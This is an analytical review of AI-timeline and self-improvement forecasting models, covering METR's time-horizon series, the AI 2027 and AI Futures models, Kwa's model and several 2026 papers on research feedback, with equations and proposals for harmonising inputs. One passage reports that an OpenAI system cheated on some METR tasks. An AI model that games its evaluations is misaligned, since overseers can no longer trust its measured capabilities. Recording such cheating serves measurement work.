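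The forecasters' inputs turned out to be poor predictions. Epoch estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train by August 2022, so the superforecasters' $35 million for 2024 was already too low when they gave it. Their median path also implies that the largest training run in 2050 will cost only about $300 million, while Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is $400 million. They disagreed with Epoch partly because its researchers used studies of algorithmic progress and of GPT-4's cost that came out after the tournament had closed. Organisers of a shared exercise would need to set a common cutoff date for data.

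### Why the forecasters' own answers were far lower

In a survey at the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster gave transformative AI by 2070 a 3.75 percent chance, and the median expert gave it 16 percent. The Direct Approach produced 53 and 65 percent from the same groups' inputs. (One line of Hadshar's post gives 35 and 46 percent instead. The 35 matches the result from Cotra's model, so the line is probably left over from the companion post.)

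With Epoch's own inputs, the model gave 76 percent, about 72 points above the superforecasters' stated belief. Using the superforecasters' inputs instead narrows that gap by 23 points, to 49. The gap with the experts' stated belief is 60 points, and using the experts' inputs narrows it by 11, also to 49.

Hadshar found that the gap doesn't arise because different people answered the two sets of questions. The model gives 54 and 64 percent even when its inputs are restricted to forecasters who also took the survey. Differing definitions explain a little of the gap. The survey counted AI as transformative only if world GDP in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15 percent, whereas the model estimates only whether the computation is available. On a survey question about artificial general intelligence, which didn't require such growth, superforecasters gave 13 percent by 2070 and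 experts 25 percent, both still about 40 points below the model.

The survey answers were not fully coherent either. Superforecasters gave growth above 15 percent a 3 percent chance by 2100, lower than the 3.75 percent they gave it by 2070. Experts gave it 10 percent by 2100 and 16 percent by 2070. But errors of this size cannot account for a 40-point difference.

The remaining explanation is that the forecasters did not accept the model. Hadshar infers from their comments that they would probably have rejected both its assumptions and the inputs that no question covered. Someone can believe that spending will grow by 8 percent a year without believing that enough computation would produce transformative AI. The tournament can't show how much of the gap comes from rejecting the model's structure and how much from expecting a much higher $T$, because nobody asked about $T$. A question about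 it would have helped to separate the two.

### Rerunning Davidson's model

In Davidson's original report, lowering the median of $T$ from about $10^{36}$ to $10^{31}$ moved the median year for full automation from 2043 to 2034 and shortened the median takeoff from 2.9 years to 1.7.

In February 2025 another researcher updated the web version of the model, whose central scenario had full automation in 2040. The first change, based on newer Epoch data, raised the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs from about 2.5 times a year to about 12 times. This alone moved the date to late 2034.

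The update also lowered $T$. It assumed that AI systems of late 2024, trained with about $10^{27}$ effective FLOP, could automate 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. Davidson's model puts about six orders of magnitude between 1 percent and full automation, so full automation would need only about $2 \times 10^{32}$ effective FLOP. This change alone moved the date to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028. Separately they brought the date forward by about five and eight years, but together by only about eleven, because faster growth saves less time when less growth is needed.

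The second change replaces an estimate from biology with an extrapolation from a judgement about current AI. The update describes this judgement as hard to ground in data and gives 1 to 10 percent as the plausible range. The update's longer scenarios, with full automation anywhere from 2026 to 2035, also come from a simpler spreadsheet model that uses some of Davidson's parameters but drops most of his model's economic and research feedbacks. The AI Futures Project's own model works from task horizons instead of a training requirement.

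### Inputs the models share

The defaults below come from Hadshar's account of Cotra's inputs, Epoch's description of the Direct Approach, Davidson's report and *GATE*'s appendix, with growth rates converted to doubling times. Organisers should collect the files that teams run, since published defaults can conflict. For example, *GATE*'s appendix caps algorithmic gains at $10^4$ in a table and at $10^5$ in the text. Where a model calculates a quantity, harmonizing more than its starting value would override part of the model.

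| Input and unit | Biological Anchors | Direct Approach | Davidson | *GATE* | Harmonize directly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training requirement $T$ (effective FLOP) | About $10^{36}$, 2020 algorithms | Calculated from scaling law, 2023 algorithms | $10^{36}$, 2020 algorithms | $10^{36.5}$, 2025 algorithms | After converting to one base year |
| Largest training run at start (dollars or FLOP) | $1 billion (2025) | $61 million (2023) | About $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $5 \times 10^{25}$ effective FLOP (2025) | After converting to one unit and year |
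| Spending on largest run (years to double) | 2.5 | 0.6 to 0.8 | About 3, once training's share of chips stops rising | Calculated | No |
| FLOP per dollar (years to double) | 2.5 | Trend in top chips plus gains from specialisation | About 3 at first, then calculated | 2.5 at first, then calculated | Starting rate only |
| Algorithmic efficiency (years to double) | 2 to 3.5 | 0.75, before adjusting from image to language models | 2.5 at first, then calculated | 1 at first, then calculated | Starting rate only |
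| Ceiling on spending for one run (share of GDP) | 1% | 0.014 to 1.5% of world GDP | About 1% of world GDP | None set; planner decides | Yes, except in *GATE* |
| Effective FLOP gap (orders of magnitude) | Not used | Not used | 4, from 20% of tasks to all | About 6, from 10% of tasks to all | After agreeing on a starting share |
| Substitution between tasks, $\rho$ (no unit) | Not used | Not used | −0.5 | −0.65 | Yes |

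## Models built on the length of tasks AI can complete

Compute-based models need a training requirement that nobody can measure. Since March 2025, forecasters have had another starting point, a measured trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, maintains the series and publishes the raw data and analysis code through its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Several teams have built forecasts on this series, but they extend the trend differently and forecast different milestones.

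### From task lengths to a date

METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. For each system it fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time a person needs. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the system's 50 percent time horizon, and the 80 percent horizon works the same way. METR found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Steady doubling is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and the simplest forecast extends that line:

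$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{t/D} \qquad\text{so}\qquad t^* = D \,\log_2 \frac{H^*}{H_0}$$

Here $H_0$ is the present horizon, $D$ is the doubling time, $H^*$ is the horizon a forecaster considers long enough for some milestone, and $t^*$ is the time until AI reaches $H^*$. In spring 2025 the best 80 percent horizon was about 15 minutes. A month and a half of work, roughly 250 hours, is 1,000 times longer, which takes ten doublings. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that horizon in early 2031. A horizon of ten years of work takes a little over 16 doublings, so AI would reach it in late 2034.

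The straight line is a good forecast only if the causes of past growth continue unchanged. Computing power may grow more slowly, or AI may speed up AI research. Horizons may also become easier to extend as they get longer. The models in this section differ mainly in which of these changes they allow for.

### AI 2027's model and an outside check

The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, came with a model that forecast the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Two of the forecasters chose 80 percent horizons for this milestone, with Eli Lifland choosing ten years and Nikola Jurkovic a month and a half.

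The simpler of the team's two methods, time-horizon extension, started at 15 minutes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, because growth had been faster than the long-run trend since 2024. It gave 45 percent weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes $D$ and each later one takes $d$ times as long as the last, $n$ doublings take

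$$D\,(1 + d + d^2 + \dots + d^{\,n-1}) = D\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

With $d = 0.9$, all the doublings together can never take more than $10D$, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite around the end of 2028. The model also assumed that AI would speed up research in the meantime, which brought the date forward. With Lifland's parameters, the median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

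In June 2025 a computational physicist writing as titotal published a long critique of the model after working through its roughly 300 lines of code. The model's write-up contained almost no equations, so titotal derived the curve from its verbal description and found that the date when the horizon becomes infinite depends only on $D$ and $d$. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, which moved the median date for a superhuman coder to 2035 but left the most likely date at 2026.

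Titotal also ran the model backwards and found that it implied algorithmic research in 2022 moved at about 0.6 times its pace without AI, which would mean AI tools were slowing researchers down. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3 to 30 percent.

Some findings concerned presentation. A widely shared graph of the scenario's forecast did not come from the code. In the team's other method, the forecasters fitted a curve to scores on a benchmark of research engineering tasks, but the simulation used dates they had entered by hand. The team replied that its write-up had listed those dates and explained the adjustments, and titotal withdrew the claim that the write-up had omitted them.

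The team traced the backward failure to a bug. The code calculated how much AI speeds up research between the present, when the multiplier was 1.1, and the arrival of the superhuman coder, when it would be 8.5. Halfway there, it used the geometric mean of the two, 3.06. Lifland had meant to interpolate only the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which gives 1.87 halfway. Fixing this moved the median forecast about nine months later. In total, the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few small ones of the team's own, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to 30. The team paid each critic $500, revised the graph, and added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

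The developers of the time-horizon model had not run it backwards before publishing, and they wrote that doing so would have exposed the bug. Organisers of an intercomparison could require such a hindcast from every team, but it would catch coding errors more reliably than bad choices of curve. Titotal fitted two accelerating curves, each with three parameters, to METR's 11 data points, and both fit about equally well. One reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was still at a few months. After the bug fix, the developers' accelerating curve matched the old data better and their exponential curve matched it worse. They attributed the good match largely to luck.

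### The AI Futures Model and its difficulty factor

The group's December 2025 replacement, the AI Futures Model, forecasts a slightly weaker milestone. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The modellers first use past growth in computing and research to convert the dates in METR's series into levels of effective compute. They then extend the relation between horizon and effective compute until the horizon is long enough:

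$$\log_{10} E_{AC} = \log_{10} E_0 + \tau\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

Here $E_0$ is today's effective compute, $\tau$ is the number of orders of magnitude required for the next doubling of the horizon, and $n$ is the number of doublings left. The result, $E_{AC}$, has the same role as Cotra's training requirement $T$, but it comes from test results instead of biology. The model then projects when effective compute will reach that level, allowing for AI's help with research.

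The results depend mostly on the difficulty factor $d$. If it is below 1, each doubling of the horizon needs less new effective compute than the last, and if it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. The team's median is 0.92. Suppose the horizon is now half an hour and an automated coder needs three years, which was Kokotajlo's first estimate. That is about 13.5 doublings, but at 0.92 they need only as much effective compute as 8.5 doublings at today's rate. Lifland's requirement of about 125 years adds more than five doublings, but these need only as much effective compute as another 1.5 at today's rate. A fortyfold disagreement about the required horizon therefore matters fairly little among people who agree that growth will accelerate, though it matters a great deal otherwise.

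With Kokotajlo's parameters, the model gave a date of 2029 for an automated coder, and with Lifland's it gave late 2030. When Kokotajlo set growth to plain exponential and changed nothing else, his date moved to 2034. When he also shortened the doubling time to four months, it moved back to 2030. One of the developers raised the factor to 0.99 in the web version, left the other settings at their defaults, and got January 2040. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, reports that the factor can move the date from 2028 to 2049 in METR's February 2026 research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

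The team's main argument for a factor below 1 is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite horizon, and a horizon can reach infinity with finite compute only if it grows faster than exponentially at some point. The team also argues that long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, skills that carry over from one long task to the next, so extending the horizon from one year to two should need fewer new skills than extending it from one minute to two.

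Titotal doubts both arguments. An AI that could do a task that takes a person a thousand years would be extremely powerful without having an infinite horizon, and AI systems have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from than of short ones. Even if the first argument is right, it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland once estimated how hard successive doublings would be before checking what his estimates implied, and they suggested that the formula speeds up too early, at short horizons. He kept it because he found no better formula that was equally simple. Until there is better evidence, a comparison would need every team to submit at least one run with $d = 1$.

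The team also broke down the change from its old model to the new one. With median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. Changes to the inputs account for roughly two of those years, about one from updated parameters and one from slower projected growth in computing and staff. Changes to the equations account for the other three. About two of these come from a smaller effect of AI on research before the milestone, partly because the old model had ignored diminishing returns, and about one from including the computing power that experiments use as a factor in research progress. The team could separate these effects because it had both models.

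The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder then moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. These are their own forecasts, which adjust the model's results for what it leaves out. The update lists four main causes but doesn't give the size of each effect: METR's new test suite, newly tested AI systems, a shorter doubling time (4 to 4.5 months instead of 5.5), and Kokotajlo's decision to cut the required horizon from three years to one after seeing what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could do.

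Later in 2026 the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate $E_{AC}$ as alternatives to the horizon. One uses AI company revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. In a simple version of the uplift method, the excess of uplift over 1 has a fixed doubling time. Kokotajlo puts uplift at 2 now and 20 for an automated coder, with a doubling time of five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If uplift were only 1.04 now, which he considers close to a lower bound, the wait would be almost two years longer.

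The three methods gave similar dates, which the group found mildly encouraging, but the methods are not independent. The same people chose the parameters for all three, and the methods share the rest of the model. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters. The update also made the forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. Members had previously differed over whether to allow for government action to slow it down.

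### Models that drop the accelerating curve

Kwa's own model, in the same METR note, leaves out the horizon altogether, because he considers it too poorly defined to pin down the difficulty factor. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and took him about 15 hours to build and write up. In it, AI automates a fraction $f$ of AI research, which follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows:

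$$f = \sigma\big(v\,[\ln(C S) - \ln E_{half}]\big) \qquad\qquad \frac{dS}{dt} = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\,\zeta}\, S^{\,1-\beta}$$

In the first equation, $C$ is computing power, $S$ is software efficiency, $E_{half}$ is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how steeply automation rises. The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps $f$ between 0 and 1. The second equation gives the growth of software efficiency. As in Davidson's model, the $L$ human researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do, so automating 99 percent of the tasks multiplies the labour on each remaining one by 100. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ measure how much extra labour and extra computing help, respectively, and $\beta$ measures how quickly further improvements get harder.

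Kwa's median date for automating 99 percent of AI research is 2032. (The note gives late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down.) The result depends most on $\beta$ and $v$, but even a $\beta$ of 0.9, near the top of his range, delays the date only to 2034. He concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or is deliberately slowed.

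That seems too strong for this evidence. Kwa describes the parameters as educated guesses, and he thinks a test on data from before 2026 is probably not feasible because AI automated so little research before 2025. In the middle of his range for $v$, going from 50 to 99 percent automation takes roughly 500,000 times as much effective compute, and nobody has observed the upper part of that curve.

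Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, kept the horizon and looked at what happens if computing power grows more slowly. They assume that the horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithms improve only through computing spent on experiments. Both the horizon and OpenAI's computing for research and training had grown at steady rates up to 2025, from which they derive a simple rule:

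$$\text{future horizon growth} = \frac{\text{past horizon growth}}{\text{past compute growth}} \times \text{future compute growth}$$

If compute grows half as fast, the time horizon also grows half as fast. With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Under OpenAI's spending forecasts, compute growth slows from about 2028. Applying the rule to those forecasts gives a one-month horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the one-month horizon arrives seven years later than the plain trend suggests, because the 80 percent horizon starts shorter and more of its growth has to happen after the slowdown.

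Two steadily rising trends can't show that one causes the other, so Whitfill and colleagues looked for separate evidence. They compared language models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose algorithms stay the same while training compute varies. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and a single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the families. But the gains levelled off for the largest models. If that levelling is real and not an effect of how developers trained them, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the evidence decisive.

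Their assumptions rule out AI researchers speeding up progress without more computing power, a possibility that drives the fastest forecasts from the AI Futures Model. They also rely on steady growth in the horizon, which newer data fit less well. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon has doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole series.

### Revisions to the shared data

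METR has revised the series repeatedly. In January, METR (2026) released a new version of its test suite with 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. It also moved to different testing software and re-estimated 14 AI systems. The 50 percent horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 9 minutes to 4. In March, METR corrected its statistical modelling, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20 percent. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours in February to about 12.

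METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the new suite as already nearly saturated, and METR now warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR obtained 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted attempts in which the system cheated. Presumably, the lowest figure counts those attempts as failures and the highest counts them as successes.

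The straight-line formula shows roughly how much these changes matter. If the doubling time is four months, a 20 percent cut in the present horizon, which is about a third of a doubling, delays a milestone by a little over a month. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than 4.5 doublings, or about 18 months at the same rate. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 has a similar effect, bringing the date forward by about 20 months over the 13.5 doublings from half an hour to three years.

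Two teams with identical equations could therefore publish dates a year or more apart because they downloaded the series in different months. Organisers would need to freeze the data at the start of a round and give the file a version number. They would also need to specify the task suite, the list of AI systems, the success rate, how to count cheating, and how to treat values above 16 hours. A frozen file goes out of date quickly, so when METR revises the series, teams could rerun unchanged models on the new version. Readers could then tell how much of the change in a date comes from the data, which they can't do with the AI Futures Project's update of early 2026.

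### Converting one milestone into another

Some of the four models' milestones can be converted into others.

| Milestone | Model | Headline result | Conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | *AI 2027* horizon extension, Lifland's parameters | August 2027, or November 2029 after corrections | The AI Futures Model can date it alongside the automated coder |
| Automated coder | AI Futures Model, December 2025 | 2029 (Kokotajlo's parameters), late 2030 (Lifland's) | From a horizon forecast, if the team states the required horizon |
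| 99% of AI research automated | Kwa's model | Mid- or late 2032 | Roughly, through the speedup of research |
| One-month horizon at 80% | Whitfill and colleagues | Seven years later than the plain trend | Into longer horizons on the same curve |

The one-month horizon is the easiest milestone to compare across models. The AI Futures Model calculates a path for the 80 percent horizon up to an automated coder, so its developers could report when it passes one month. Whitfill and colleagues could also estimate a date for the automated coder by extending their curve to the horizon it requires. That would take 3.6 doublings beyond one month if the requirement is one year and about 10.6 if it is 125 years, so the date would depend heavily on whose requirement they used.

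Converting between 50 and 80 percent reliability horizons with a fixed ratio would give the wrong date, because the ratio varies between models. In METR's February figures, the 50 percent horizon was about 6 times the 80 percent horizon for GPT-4 and about 14 times for Claude Opus 4.6.

Kwa's milestone of 99 percent automation has no equivalent horizon, but his model implies a speedup of $1/(1-f)$ when a fraction $f$ of the work is automated, which is a hundredfold at 99 percent. The AI Futures Project puts coding uplift at the automated coder at between 20 and 32. That would correspond to 95 to 97 percent automation in Kwa's model, so his milestone would come somewhat later. The match is only approximate, because Kwa counts all AI research, including the choice of experiments, while the AI Futures Model treats that choice as a separate skill from coding. Both models can still report a speedup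 directly, so it would be a better common output for them than either milestone. The model by Whitfill and colleagues doesn't produce a speedup, so the exercise could compare it with the others only on horizons.

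## Models of AI speeding up its own development

How fast AI progresses after a milestone depends largely on how much each generation of AI improves the research behind the next. Davidson's takeoff model and the AI Futures Model both include this feedback along with dozens of other parameters. Four papers from 2026 study it almost in isolation. Their models build on much the same growth equation, but the papers differ on whether progress would accelerate by itself, so they are a good test of how much disagreement shared parameters could resolve.

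### The research feedback equation

The equation comes from a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones. In the version for AI, $A$ is software efficiency, so doubling $A$ halves the computation needed for a given result. Its growth rate is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$$

Here $\dot A$ is the change in $A$ per year, $R$ is research input and $\delta$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra research input helps. Modellers usually keep it at or below 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as efficiency rises.

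If software efficiency $A$ and research input $R$ both grow at constant rates, $R^{\lambda}$ must grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$, so $A$ grows $\lambda/\beta$ times as fast as $R$. This ratio is $r$, the returns to research. Economists can therefore estimate $r$ by dividing the growth rate of $A$ by the growth rate of $R$.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so $R$ rises in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r$ is above 1. With $\lambda = 1$, ten doublings of $A$ quadruple the growth rate if $\beta = 0.8$ ($1{,}024^{0.2} = 4$) and cut it to a quarter if $\beta = 1.2$. With $\beta = 0.8$, each doubling takes 13 percent less time than the one before, so if the first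 takes a year, the formula gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years.

Estimates of $r$ lie on both sides of 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists central estimates including 0.83 from computer chess, 1.26 from computer vision and 1.89 from language models. All have wide margins of error, and of these three only the language-model range is entirely above 1.

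### How a shortage of computing power can stop the acceleration

The derivation treats AI labour as the only thing that research needs. AI researchers also need computing power for experiments, and whether more labour can make up for a lack of it depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. In a common formula, with labour $L$ and experimental computing $E$ weighted equally,

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 L^{\rho} + \tfrac12 E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho} \qquad\qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

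Davidson's takeoff model and *GATE* set this kind of $\rho$ between tasks to −0.5 and −0.65, which correspond to $\sigma$ values of 0.67 and 0.61.

Suppose $L$ and $E$ both start at 1, and labour then grows a thousandfold while experimental computing stays fixed. Research input rises about 270-fold if $\sigma$ is 2, about 32-fold if it is 1, and only twofold if it is 0.5. When $\sigma$ is below 1, research input has a ceiling, and improvements keep getting harder to find. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, ten doublings of $A$ made growth four times faster when labour was the only input. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and fixed experimental computing, the same ten doublings make it 128 times slower. In practice companies keep buying chips, so growth would fall towards a rate set by the supply of chips instead of stopping.

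Nobody has a good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to infer it from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing, but their results were inconclusive. The paper suggests that AI companies could run experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computing each team gets. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

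Algorithms that AI can't improve can also limit software progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient, the total computation falls by just under half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a growth spurt.

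### Whether the feedback is strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues model a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

$$r \;\times\; (\text{research gain per ECI point}) \;\times\; (\text{ECI points per unit of } \ln A) \;>\; 1$$

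They set $r$ at 1 because training efficiency has roughly tripled each year, as have research staff and computing. They take the last factor, 6.5, from the historical relation between ECI scores and training compute, assuming that better algorithms help as much as more computing. Each ECI point would therefore have to raise research effort by about 15 percent (1 divided by 6.5).

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence on the remaining factor, how much each point of capability raises engineers' productivity, so they estimate it roughly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, but Cunningham and colleagues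 think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They conclude that the feedback loop does not yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. OpenAI, for example, reported that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

The conclusion is fairly sensitive to $r$. The same paper cites an estimate by Anson Ho that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year across the whole development process. With that number and unchanged research growth, $r$ would be 2.1, each ECI point would need to raise productivity by only about 7 percent, and the generous 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs may have grown faster in the period Ho studied, which would bring $r$ back down. Technical workers in a METR survey also reported lower productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 percent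 a point, which is too little even with an $r$ of 2.1.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, objects to treating research as one quantity. In the basic equation, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore splits AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the research output of each unit of computing on those tasks.

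Acceleration needs both. If AI can do 90 percent of tasks and $\sigma$ is 0.61, the tasks left to people limit research to about 370 times what people could do alone, however many AI researchers there are. Davidson's takeoff model has a limit of the same form, but its $\sigma$ of 0.67 would put it at about 1,000 times. Capability has to keep raising the limit, but without better efficiency it only spreads a fixed number of chips over more tasks. In the long run, the slower of the two sets the pace, so each needs a return above 1:

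$$r_E = \frac{g_\nu}{g_R} = \frac{0.92}{0.86} = 1.07 \qquad\qquad r_C = \frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R} = \frac{1.31 \times 0.46 \times 1.93}{0.39 \times 0.86} \approx 3.5$$

Growth rates are in logarithms per year. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year ($g_\nu$) and research staff about 2.4-fold ($g_R$). METR found that the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 ($g_h$), and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software ($s$). The parameter $k$ describes how research work is spread over short and long tasks. At $k = 1.31$, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Tadepalli estimated $k$ from 96 tasks in METR's test suite, which are mostly software tasks and may not resemble AI research.

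He varied all six inputs over their plausible ranges in 200,000 simulated draws. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of the draws, a share he stresses is not a probability. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of draws, and knowing its growth rate exactly would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

Estimates of that growth rate differ more than tenfold. The highest that Tadepalli uses is 1.17 a year, from the falling price of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions. The lowest is 0.09, from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and found that only about 2.6-fold of it did not depend on larger training runs. If 0.09 were right, $r_E$ would be about 0.1, and a loop on fixed hardware would soon fizzle out. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that the past may be a poor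 guide here. Developers may have found algorithms that need large training runs because their training runs were getting larger, and they might find other kinds if computing stopped growing.

### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector also raises the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, so a software loop that is too weak to accelerate on its own may still accelerate when combined with the others.

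In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation in other sectors led to a mathematical singularity (infinite output at a finite date) within six years. This result held despite bottlenecks as long as the automation of tasks advanced fast enough. The six-year figure assumes that software research is fully automated, and timeline models estimate when that will happen.

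In Cunningham and colleagues' version of the condition, the loops' contributions add up, and the threshold is a total of 1. Their 9 percent gain per ECI point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56, so the other loops would need to supply 0.44. If larger training runs were the only other channel, each ECI point would have to raise the output that funds computing by about 7 percent. That is far more than any effect visible in GDP. It is more plausible if the output is AI companies' revenue, which has grown about threefold a year, although investors currently pay for much of their computing. Cunningham and colleagues left these loops out of their calibration for simplicity and because they expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

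### How long each round takes

All of these models treat improvement as continuous, but an AI system has to be finished before it can help build the next one. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time and shows how strongly growth depends on it. Suppose $\dot A = A^2$ and $A$ starts at 1. In continuous time, $A$ becomes infinite after one year. If each round takes a year instead, $A$ is 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 after one to four years, so it grows extremely fast but never becomes infinite.

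Ord proves that $A$ can only become infinite at a finite date if the rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. For example, if the first round took two years and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into four years. But training runs, experiments and building chip factories all take some minimum time. Ord thinks it more likely that growth speeds up while the rounds shorten, then settles at a steady machine-speed rate, and finally levels off as AI nears some limit. He doesn't calibrate the model, so he gives no dates.

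His objection matters more late in a takeoff than early. In the example with $\beta = 0.8$, the doubling time falls from one year to three months over ten doublings. If a round yields about one doubling and cannot take less than three months, the limit starts to matter only after efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

Ord also doubts that an infinite task horizon would mean much. An AI system could reach one by making no mistakes on the kinds of task in METR's suite, while still lacking other abilities such as creativity or learning on the job. The AI Futures Project's main argument for an accelerating horizon starts from an AI that beats people at tasks of every length, so the argument depends on how broad those tasks are.

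### What shared parameters would and would not settle

The papers differ in what they ask as well as in their numbers.

| Paper | Returns to research | Computing power | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | 1.0 | Fixed in the calibrated condition | Does progress already sustain its own acceleration? |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 for efficiency, about 3.5 for capability | Fixed | Would progress keep accelerating in the long run? |
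| Davidson and colleagues | Based on trends in AI progress | Grows as output pays for more | Does automating research make growth explosive? |
| Ord | No values | No values | Can capability become infinite at a finite date? |

Shared parameters would remove much of the disagreement about $r$, even without new evidence about how AI research works. Tadepalli counts only staff as research input, which grows at 0.86 a year in logarithms, while Cunningham and colleagues also count computing, which raises the growth rate to about 1.10. With 1.10 in Tadepalli's formula, the return to efficiency falls from 1.07 to 0.84, and his central estimate no longer implies acceleration. If he also used their growth rate for algorithms, the return would be exactly 1.

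Organisers would have to check definitions first, because the papers use the same symbols for different things. Ord uses $r$ for the exponent $1+\lambda-\beta$, not the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. Both are above 1 under the same conditions, but with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.4$ the exponent is 1.1 and the ratio is 1.25, so a team that entered one in place of the other would get the wrong speed. The elasticity $\sigma$ is a more serious problem. In Tadepalli's model it measures how well research tasks, and therefore human and AI labour, can replace one another, while for the compute bottleneck it measures how well labour can replace experiments. AI can get around a shortage of human labour by learning to do more tasks, but it cannot get around a shortage of experiments that way. Giving every team the same value of $\sigma$ would therefore not make the models any more alike.

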